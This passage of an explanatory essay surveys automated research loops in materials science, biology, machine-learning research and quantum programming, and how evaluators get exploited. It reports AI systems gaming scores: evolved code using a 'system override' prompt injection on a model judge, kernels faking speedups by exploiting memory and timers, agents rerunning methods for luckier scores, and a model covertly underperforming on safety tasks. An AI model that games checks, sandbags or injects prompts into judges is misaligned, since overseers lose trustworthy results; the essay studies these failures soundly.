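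The corrected paper is still solid evidence that an automated laboratory can make many of the compounds it attempts, which is useful even when the compounds are already known. It no longer supports the claim that the laboratory discovered dozens of new materials. The evidence for the 36 successes comes from the original team, though the journal's reviewers checked the new analysis.

The case also shows how misinterpreting a result can affect later experiments. If the software wrongly records a success, the laboratory may stop trying other recipes for that compound and may base later choices on the mistake. A person who checks the patterns months later can correct the paper, but by then the loop may have skipped experiments it would otherwise have run.

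### Repairs, drift and waiting time

The A-Lab has since become faster, and Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people maintain the machines and direct the research. For battery materials, the laboratory also measures how well ions move through a sample. This directly tests a property that researchers want, but it doesn't establish what the material is.

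People also have to fix problems that the robots can't. Racks jam, samples spill and starting materials run out, and if the robots can't recover by themselves, work stops until someone steps in. At night, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

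The staffing of the Ginkgo project also indicates how much work remains for people, although automation moved much of the work away from pipetting. Ginkgo's employees wrote all the robot protocols. Smith and colleagues credit eight people with handling supplies and manual experiments, and six others with monitoring the laboratory remotely.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that are harder to notice than a jammed rack: silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and protocols with unclear instructions. In a closed loop, such errors can look like scientific results. For example, if a robot fails to add an ingredient, a good mixture can look like a bad one, and the system may then avoid similar mixtures.

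Inaccurate pipetting caused trouble early in the Ginkgo project. GPT-5 noted large differences between wells that should have been identical, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. Even the average of four such wells is uncertain by about 20%, which is too much to detect a 10% improvement in a mixture. People traced part of the problem to the stock solutions. They diluted some so that the robot could dispense them more accurately, replaced an ingredient with a version less likely to form solid particles, and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. Typical variation then fell to 17%, and the uncertainty of a four-well average to about 8.5%.

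An instrument can also drift, so that the same sample gives a different reading at the end of a run than at the beginning. The Chalmers team measured reference samples throughout each run to correct for this. It also randomized the order of the samples, so that drift wouldn't consistently favor one condition, and inserted blank samples to detect material left over from earlier ones. More than a third of its mass spectrometer measurements (336 of 976) were of reference samples.

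Large plates allow more tests but don't speed up the biological steps. Each yeast experiment needed 20 hours of growth, and most protein mixtures also had to incubate for 20 hours. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Others spent only six hours in a different machine that shook them. Because the backlog changed the experimental conditions, the team gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times from round 3 onward so it could at least account for the difference.

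A robot may be unable to carry out even good instructions. R&D World describes tests of AutoLabs, a system whose AI agents write instructions for a chemistry robot. The robot's software accepted the instructions for four of five experiments every time and had occasional problems with the fifth, but the robot completed only two of the five in full. The tests used a single instrument in one laboratory, so it's unclear how well the system would work elsewhere.

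Another laboratory may have different pipettes, incubators or batches of lysate, and the written protocol may leave out details that matter. Ginkgo's results changed tenfold between two kinds of container in the same laboratory, so a recipe that specifies only the ingredients is incomplete. Neither the Chalmers team nor Ginkgo reports repeating its main experiments at a second site. A shared file format can help another laboratory send the same commands to its robots, but people still have to run reference samples there to check whether the commands produce the same result.

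## Loops that run machine-learning research and data analysis

Machine learning is the easiest field in which to close the loop, after mathematics and software. Much of its research takes place entirely on computers, so the loop needs no wet-lab equipment. An experiment is a program that trains or tests a model, and a language model can write that program. The result usually arrives within minutes or hours, and another laboratory can rerun the same files.

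Interpreting a score is harder. In the cap set problem, the aim was simply to find a larger valid set, but a machine-learning researcher usually wants to know something more general, such as whether a new training method makes image classifiers more accurate. Suppose the new method scores 82% on a benchmark (a standard test) and the old one scores 80%. The new method may be better, but the gain could also come from a lucky random starting point, more careful tuning of its settings, or a quirk of the benchmark. Ruling these out takes repeated runs, equal tuning and tests on other datasets, and a loop that optimizes only for a higher score isn't rewarded for doing any of them.

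### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist tries to automate the whole research process, including the write-up. Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, developed it with several universities and released a first version in 2024 and a second in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The first version modifies a human-written program that trains a small model on a standard task, while the second writes its code from scratch.

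Both versions begin by building an archive of ideas. In the first version, each idea has a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the language model's scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. It then runs the experiments, takes notes on the results, and uses the notes to write a paper in the standard conference format.

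The first version works through a plan of up to five experiments. If the code crashes, the system reads the error message and tries to repair it, up to four times. The second version divides the work into stages:

| Stage | Task | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a basic version of the experiment working | The prototype runs |
| Tuning | Adjust the settings | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets |
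| Main experiments | Carry out the research plan | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablations | Remove or vary parts of the method | The computing budget runs out |

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of experiments. A model writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code and plots the results. A second model, which can read images, checks the plots for problems such as missing labels. If the code crashes or the plots are faulty, the system marks the experiment as buggy and may try to repair it later. Otherwise, it may build on the experiment. At the end of a stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next.

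In one run, The AI Scientist studied shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. For example, if most pictures of the digit 3 are red, a classifier may learn to identify 3s by their color. The AI Scientist proposed to reduce such shortcuts by slowing learning in the parts of the network that learn fastest. It built a set of colored digits to test this, tuned the strength of the slowdown, fixed a crash, and added photographs of faces and birds. In its ablations, it varied details such as how long to wait before applying the slowdown.

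No metric measures whether a study like this is sound or worth doing, so the loop relies on language models, the weakest kind of evaluator, to decide which experiments to continue and to grade the finished paper.

### How good is the automated reviewer?

The system's Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. Lu and colleagues tested it on past submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected, so guessing gives about 50%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in an earlier experiment on reviewer agreement at another conference, NeurIPS.

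The same average hides opposite kinds of error:

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer is much more lenient than the human reviewers, which matters if most of the papers are bad. Suppose 10 of 100 machine-written papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of them and 47 of the other 90, while the human reviewers would accept about five good papers and 15 bad ones. Using the Automated Reviewer as a filter would therefore lose fewer good papers but leave people with far more bad ones to read.

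Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer's scores for the AI Scientist's papers rose clearly with newer language models and with more computing time. But a lenient reviewer may also reward better writing, so the scores don't measure how much the research itself improved.

### The peer-review trial

Human reviewers gave a more independent verdict. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three papers generated by the second version to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any accepted paper.

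The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At a 70% rate, three typical submissions would get about two acceptances on average, and one or none about a fifth of the time. Given its result, The AI Scientist could therefore be as good as a typical author at the workshop or considerably worse. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The team's own reviewers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

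Reviewers mostly judge what a paper reports and seldom rerun its code, so they could easily miss failures that Lu and colleagues list, including code that doesn't implement the stated idea, mistakes in the experiments and inaccurate citations. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an outside test of the system's first version, reported that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also classed established techniques as new, and some of its papers contained invented numerical results.

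Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, reasonably concludes that such evidence shows a system can automate much of the work of producing a paper when the experiments are computational, but not that the system can make discoveries in science generally.

### Analyzing existing data

Other systems analyze data that people have already collected. Each test is again a piece of code, but the system can't collect a missing observation. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research goal. For up to 12 hours, it alternates between analyzing the data and reading papers, and it uses what it finds to choose the next questions. Its final report links every statement to code or a publication.

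In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had outside scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports. The scientists judged 79% accurate overall, with rates of about 86% for results of data analysis, 82% for claims about the literature, and 58% for statements that combined or interpreted the evidence.

This order makes sense because both a scientist and the system can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but neither has a comparable way to check an interpretation. Yet the interpretation is usually what a reader wants from the report. Errors can also add up. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three.

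### Anthropic's automated researchers

A loop can avoid much of this problem if people choose a question that existing tests can answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), deception, invented facts, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They tried to improve small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

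For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chooses a training method. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so it can't adjust the rationale afterward. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and follows the rules, which forbid using test data or copying a stronger model's behavior. The code then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scores it.

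The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents try to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Closing 50% of one gap and 30% of the other gives about 39%. Closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. The evaluator also rejects a method if the trained model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

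The scores rose on all ten failures. On a separate test for each failure, which the agents never saw, the top method always beat the untrained model. The team then used these test scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gain persisted. The chosen methods also reduced the bad behavior in almost all conditions of an audit called Petri, in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke another into misbehaving. Petri is a better test of these methods than the unseen tests because it wasn't used to choose them.

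Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not generalize when the agents optimized for only one benchmark. Using several tests seems to have been important for getting a real change in behavior.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

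The loop's result is impressive, but the comparison between human and AI ideas isn't fair. The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their proposals. The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores (a later section explains why this matters). And the agents had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

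In a more informative comparison, the team started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. When the agents in both groups could revise their methods after every result, starting from an expert's idea made no detectable difference to performance on these tasks. The agents without a human idea still depended on human research, because they began by reading the literature.

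Their methods reflect that reading. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power-seeking, 95% used a standard form of training on preferred and rejected answers. The agents mostly found good versions of known methods, much as AlphaEvolve did with mathematical constructions. In two extra runs, the team accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the audits one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

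The team also tried removing parts of the system while working on sycophancy. Without the forum where agents exchange results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results are weak evidence about which parts matter, because each figure comes from a single run and the complete system's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the score fell without the forum.

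Finally, the team tested whether a weaker model can help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was no longer an independent test because the agent was optimizing for its score.

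### Why "well-characterized" matters

All of this worked because people had already defined each failure, built tests for it, and checked those tests carefully. The agents had to find a training method that improved the scores, while held-out tests and audits exposed methods that improved little beyond those scores. A monitor flagged cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of the flagged attempts, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

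frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they don't fully trust, because anyone can check the number. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

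When a research question has no clear criteria for success, a loop can produce a convincing answer that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls this problem undetected systematic errors, and it could happen even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. Alignment research includes many tasks of this kind, and the paper argues that neither people nor AI agents would reliably catch the mistakes in them. Developers could then release a dangerous model believing they had shown it to be safe, whereas if the research had failed to find a solution, they would know they didn't have one.

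Chen and colleagues recognize this limit. The agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, because it has no benchmark. Other failures may appear only when a model works independently for days, and a loop that depends on 30-minute experiments can't run such long tests hundreds of times.

### Can models judge research proposals?

If there is no test to run, someone has to judge the research directly. TASTE measures how well models can do this before any experiment is done. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts on them 60% of the time.

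The experts also found the proposals hard to judge. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and four researchers from an experienced group of ten scored each one. At first, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their scores, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 77% estimate of human performance therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and agreement on ordinary proposals would be lower.

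The 19 models in the test scored between about 41% and 60%. Only Fable 5 scored clearly above chance, and only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though, as Baig and colleagues point out, they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

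Some of the errors have specific causes. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, although they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that question in 42% of cases. Removing the question improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69%, according to Baig and colleagues. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap.

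A reader commenting on Baig and colleagues' summary also objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A more basic limit is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong about which ideas will work. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers overrated the model-written ideas until other researchers had carried them out. A low TASTE score shows that a model can't replace an expert's opinion, but it doesn't show that the research the model prefers would turn out worse.

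### Judging with results in hand

Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended machine-learning problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the experiments, so a model couldn't win just by being a better programmer. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor or 120 hours in total, whichever ran out first.

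The multiplier is the computing human experts needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing the model needed, so a model that needs half as much gets a 2. The standard for each task was the best attempt among those of at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but the whole interval is above 1.

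Sherburn estimates that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This apparent acceleration disappears if one compares the models' final performance instead of the computing they needed. The doubling time is then 14.6 months throughout.

The results of TASTE and TasteVal are compatible. In TASTE, a model judges a plan before anyone has tried it, while TasteVal lets a model make a poor first choice, see the result and correct it. TasteVal also supplies the problem and a way to score progress. So a model may be good at running a loop on a question that people have picked but poor at picking the question itself.

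A loop can also go wrong if the model doesn't make a serious attempt at a task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, considers this finding extremely alarming. In a closed loop, a poor result from such an attempt would count as evidence against the idea being tested, and later experiments would avoid that idea.

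## Loopholes in the evaluator and how they are closed

A *loophole* lets a candidate score well without having the property the score was meant to measure. Loopholes are common because it is often easier to check something close to the property than the property itself. People who write an evaluator tend to think of the candidates that other people would propose, but a search that tries thousands of programs also reaches very odd ones. If one of those scores well, the loop will use it to produce more.

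### A function checked at 101 points

Suppose the task is to find a function f that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average there. The right answer is f(x) = 0, with an average of 0. The evaluator can't try infinitely many points, so it checks only the multiples of 1/100. Now consider

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

At x = k/100 this equals −sin²(kπ), which is 0, so the function passes all 101 checks. Everywhere else it is negative, and halfway between two neighboring check points it reaches −1. Its average is −1/2, which beats the right answer. A million times the same function also passes and has an average of −500,000, so there is no limit to the score. (In ordinary computer arithmetic, the values at the check points come out as tiny negative numbers, but evaluators usually tolerate rounding errors of that size.)

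Whether this gap does any harm depends on the search. If the candidates are polynomials of degree 3 or less, Simpson's rule gives their average exactly:

average of f = (f(0) + 4·f(1/2) + f(1)) / 6

The evaluator checks all three of these points, so a polynomial that passes cannot have a negative average. It may dip slightly below zero between the points, but this gives it no advantage. The evaluator is therefore good enough for a search over cubics, but it is useless for a search over programs.

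### Cheating in the 67 mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve found loopholes in several evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and give two main examples of its cause, evaluators that checked a constraint only at sample points and evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Tao explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve therefore put many of the points in almost the same place. If four points lie within a billionth of one another, their distances from any fifth point also agree to within a billionth.

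The paper's version of the score scales each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, a kind mathematicians already knew existed, but it found none in which every vertex has four.

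The problem with cheap models appeared in a logic puzzle the team invented. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The evolved program could ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. A cheap language model played each guard, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

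AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. They scored only $83, because the models playing the guards got confused by questions about how they would answer another question. Clearer wording raised the score to $94. The next idea, which appeared in comments in the evolved code, was *prompt injection*, which means writing text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. The final program told the guard that a system override had suspended its role and that it now had to tell the truth. This broke the rules of the puzzle, but the evaluator gave it the full $110.

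In a second game, programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that knew it. AlphaEvolve found ways to phrase questions that made the model reveal the formula in its reply. The team closed this loophole by restricting the model to yes-or-no answers, but many of those answers were wrong. A better model would have been expensive, since testing a single program took hundreds of calls to the model.

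### The speedups that Sakana AI withdrew

The best-known software case involves *kernels* written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The evaluator had to check that each kernel produced the right output and measure how long it took.

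Outside users soon ran the code. One found that it made things three times slower, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a bug in Sakana AI's code. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologized, made the evaluation code more robust and began revising its paper and results. The statement also credits a reader's tests with exposing the problem, as quoted in *AI CUDA Engineer*.

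*Kevin* (2025) describes how memory reuse can defeat a correctness check in the benchmark KernelBench. The evaluator ran the original code before the new kernel, and the kernel's output could end up in memory that still held the original code's correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass, and it would be fast because it did less work. Running the new kernel first fixed the problem.

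Timing measurements can also be wrong. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that learned by trial and error moved work into extra processing queues, which distorted KernelBench's timer and produced an entirely artificial speedup of 18 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts a later study by Sakana AI's researchers that found kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels had the outputs for particular inputs written into the code.

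Such kernels are not rare. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, checks led to the rejection of 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common exploits were:

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
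| Replaced the function that measures time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did part of the work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored correct results during the check and reused them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

These figures count only the exploits that the checks detected. The first exploit, lowering precision, is a legitimate way to save time if the user can accept the loss, so the evaluator's error tolerance has to reflect what the user needs.

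### Exact arithmetic and bounds between points

Exact arithmetic, which uses whole numbers and fractions instead of rounded decimals, stops candidates from exploiting rounding errors, but it is slower. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast but exploitable evaluator that used rounded numbers and a slow but reliable one that used exact fractions.

Exact arithmetic can also narrow the problem. In one task, the goal was to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. Rounding makes it impossible to verify that a point lies exactly on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This ruled out some valid arrangements. Exact arithmetic also doesn't help with the toy function above, which is exactly 0 at every point the evaluator checks.

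A finer grid doesn't solve that problem either. Checking multiples of 1/1000 catches −sin²(100πx) but not −sin²(1000πx). Random points would catch both, but they can miss a narrow dip. If the function is negative only on an interval of width 1/10,000, a thousand random points will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000).

The remedy is a bound on what can happen between the points. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction. No point in the interval is more than 1/200 from a check point, so f can't fall by more than L/200 on the way there. The evaluator can therefore accept f safely if

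f(k/100) ≥ L/200 for every k from 0 to 100

The slope of −sin²(100πx) reaches 100π, or about 314, so its values at the check points would have to be at least 1.57 to pass. They are 0, so the evaluator rejects the function. But it also rejects some good functions. The slope of x² reaches 2, so its values at the check points would have to be at least 0.01, and it fails at x = 0. Adding 0.01 to the function fixes this but makes its score slightly worse. The evaluator also has to calculate L itself, because a candidate could pass by supplying a value that was too low. One way to calculate it is *interval arithmetic*, which uses ranges that are certain to contain the true values.

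Georgiev and colleagues used the same principle for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the movement as a list of positions. A sofa could cut through a wall between two listed positions without the evaluator detecting it. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

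With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates. The team estimates the shape's true volume at 1.84, about 0.03 above the stricter score.

### Hidden tests, second evaluators and inspection

When the property is too complicated for such a bound, the evaluator can keep some of its tests hidden. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) calls strict hidden testing essential for kernels, since a model can't hard-code the right answers for inputs it has never seen. HorizonMath, the benchmark of unsolved problems, hides part of the answer instead. When a problem asks for the formula behind a number, the prompt shows at most five significant figures, while the evaluator compares up to 20 digits (Wang et al.). A formula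 merely adjusted to fit the first five would almost certainly fail on the rest.

Hidden tests lose their value if their results go back into the loop. *KernelBench-Verified* warns that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could change its output to pass those tests without fixing the underlying bug. A loop therefore needs two sets of tests, one to guide the search and one to use only at the end. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this idea to thousands of AI agent runs by comparing the score that an agent optimizes with its results on held-back tasks.

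Hidden tests also can't reveal a drawback that nobody thought to measure. *KernelBench-Verified* found that 28% of the best model's kernels increased peak memory use, which a score based only on speed and correct output would miss.

A second evaluator helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such evaluators each pass one bad candidate in a hundred, only one in ten thousand gets past both. *SOL-ExecBench* combines tests on the running kernel with a language model that reads its code. Google followed the simulator tests of its scheduling rule with measurements on real machines, which don't share the simulator's assumptions. But two evaluators based on the same misunderstanding of the task will pass the same bad candidates. A language model that reads code may also be manipulated, as the models playing the guards were.

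People can catch exploits that no automatic check covers, and *CUDA-L1* reports that such cases often need careful human inspection. Implausible results are a good place to start, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense. The main limit is time, since nobody can read thousands of candidates. People therefore tend to inspect only the top-scoring candidates, and by then the loop may have used most of its budget improving an exploit.

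A formal proof can cover every case at once, as the Lean proof about Kakeya sets did for infinitely many primes, but it proves only the statement that someone wrote down. For example, it is easy to prove that −sin²(100πx) is non-negative at every multiple of 1/100. That proof would be valid, but the function is negative everywhere else, so it would still be wrong if it had to be non-negative for all x.

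### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

Formal proof matters most when testing is impossible, as it is for most useful quantum programs. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, and a full description of n qubits can take 2^n numbers. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 numbers, and many useful programs need thousands of qubits. Ordinary computers can therefore simulate only small or specially restricted programs, and today's quantum computers can't run the large ones either.

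In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini 4 write quantum programs and prove in Lean that the programs are correct and how many resources they use. For each problem, people wrote a *specification*, a Lean file that states what the program must do and how to calculate its resource use. The agents then filled in the program, its resource use and the proofs.

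The proofs use *Hoare logic*, which describes a program by a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterward. Working backward from the second condition through each step of the program gives the condition that the input has to meet. For example, if a step adds 1 to x and x must end up at least 5, then x must start at least 4. A quantum state can satisfy a condition to a degree between 0 and 1, so the proof has to show that the final condition holds at least to the degree that the initial one did.

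For most of the problems, the cost is

cost = Q · T

where Q is the number of qubits and T is the number of *T gates*, a type of operation that is expensive on error-corrected quantum computers. These are logical qubits, each of which a real machine would build from many unreliable physical ones.

The agents could edit their own files, so they could have made a problem easier by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding an axiom. A separate program therefore compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. It accepted a submission only if all the definitions matched, the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and the proved cost matched the claimed cost.

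### What the agents found

Four of the five problems used this measure of cost:

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, an arithmetic routine | More than 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | More than 290 times |
| How hydrogen fuel slows an alpha particle (fusion) | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule (photochemistry) | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.22 times |
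| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was searching a list with several queries at once. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

The largest reduction, about 290-fold for arcsine programs, depended least on formal proof. These programs can use a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can simulate in seconds, so the agents first searched with conventional tests. That alone cut the cost about 260-fold, to 4.15 × 10^5. The agents then lifted the restriction and relied on Lean, which lowered the cost by another 11%. The 290-fold figure is also relative to a method from 2018, and it may be partly so large because few people had tried to improve that method.

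The fusion result is better evidence for the value of proof. The program simulates an alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 protons. The simulation runs in many small steps, and the number of steps depends on the strongest interactions the program must be able to handle. Much of the earlier program's computation came from allowing for many electrons crowding together, which is impossible because at most two electrons, with opposite spins, can occupy the same point on the program's grid.

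The agents exploited this rule by switching to a description based on the electrons' positions. The new program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. The combined reduction is 12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338, or about 11.7, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues used a stricter baseline than the best published cost of 2.26 × 10^12. They first applied other researchers' recent improvements, which roughly halved that cost. Measured against the published figure, their reduction would have been about fivefold instead of 2.49-fold.

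Several teams of agents worked on each simulation. They shared verified programs and notes on failed ideas through a wiki, and every four hours they discussed unproven ideas in an online conference. On average, 61% of the improvement came from a team's own ideas, 24% from the conferences and 15% from the wiki. Lean made sharing safer because a team could build on another's proof without checking it by hand. One note proving that a shortcut couldn't work led two other teams to drop similar proposals.

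### What the proofs leave open

The frozen specifications also had loopholes. Some candidates scored better by exploiting how a specification counted *Toffoli gates*, which act on three qubits, without improving the program. The proofs were valid under the specification as written. People and agents noticed the problem, and the researchers revised the specification.

A specification can also demand too much. For fusion, the program had to be correct only for physically possible arrangements of electrons, so the agents could use the rule against crowding. For photochemistry, it had to be correct even for impossible inputs, because the earlier program was, and this ruled out the trick that had worked so well for fusion. The enzyme specification also fixed one mathematical description of the molecule, although much of the recent progress on such problems has come from better descriptions.

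A proof shows that the program simulates the given equations to within a stated error, not that the equations describe the physics correctly. The enzyme model covers 63 electrons in 58 orbitals, and chemists would have to judge whether that is enough to predict how the enzyme acts on a drug. The proofs also cover only the new programs' computing requirements. The 11.8-fold reduction for fusion depends on an earlier requirement that the team calculated from a published formula.

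The resource measure also simplifies the hardware. It treats halving the qubits as equally valuable as halving the T gates, but early machines will probably be more limited by qubits than by T gates. This equal weighting matters little for the three simulations, since the new programs use fewer of both. The measure also leaves out the machine's physical layout and the details of error correction. Even the improved fusion program needs about 10^11 T gates per run (4.59 × 10^14 divided by 4,338), while researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform roughly a million operations.

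People therefore still have to read the specification carefully, though they can skip most of the rest. In *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), AI agents proved nine quantum algorithms correct. Once people had checked the shared framework, they still had to review less than 1% of the code behind each algorithm. A mistake in that small part can make the rest irrelevant, as with the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that left out a condition.

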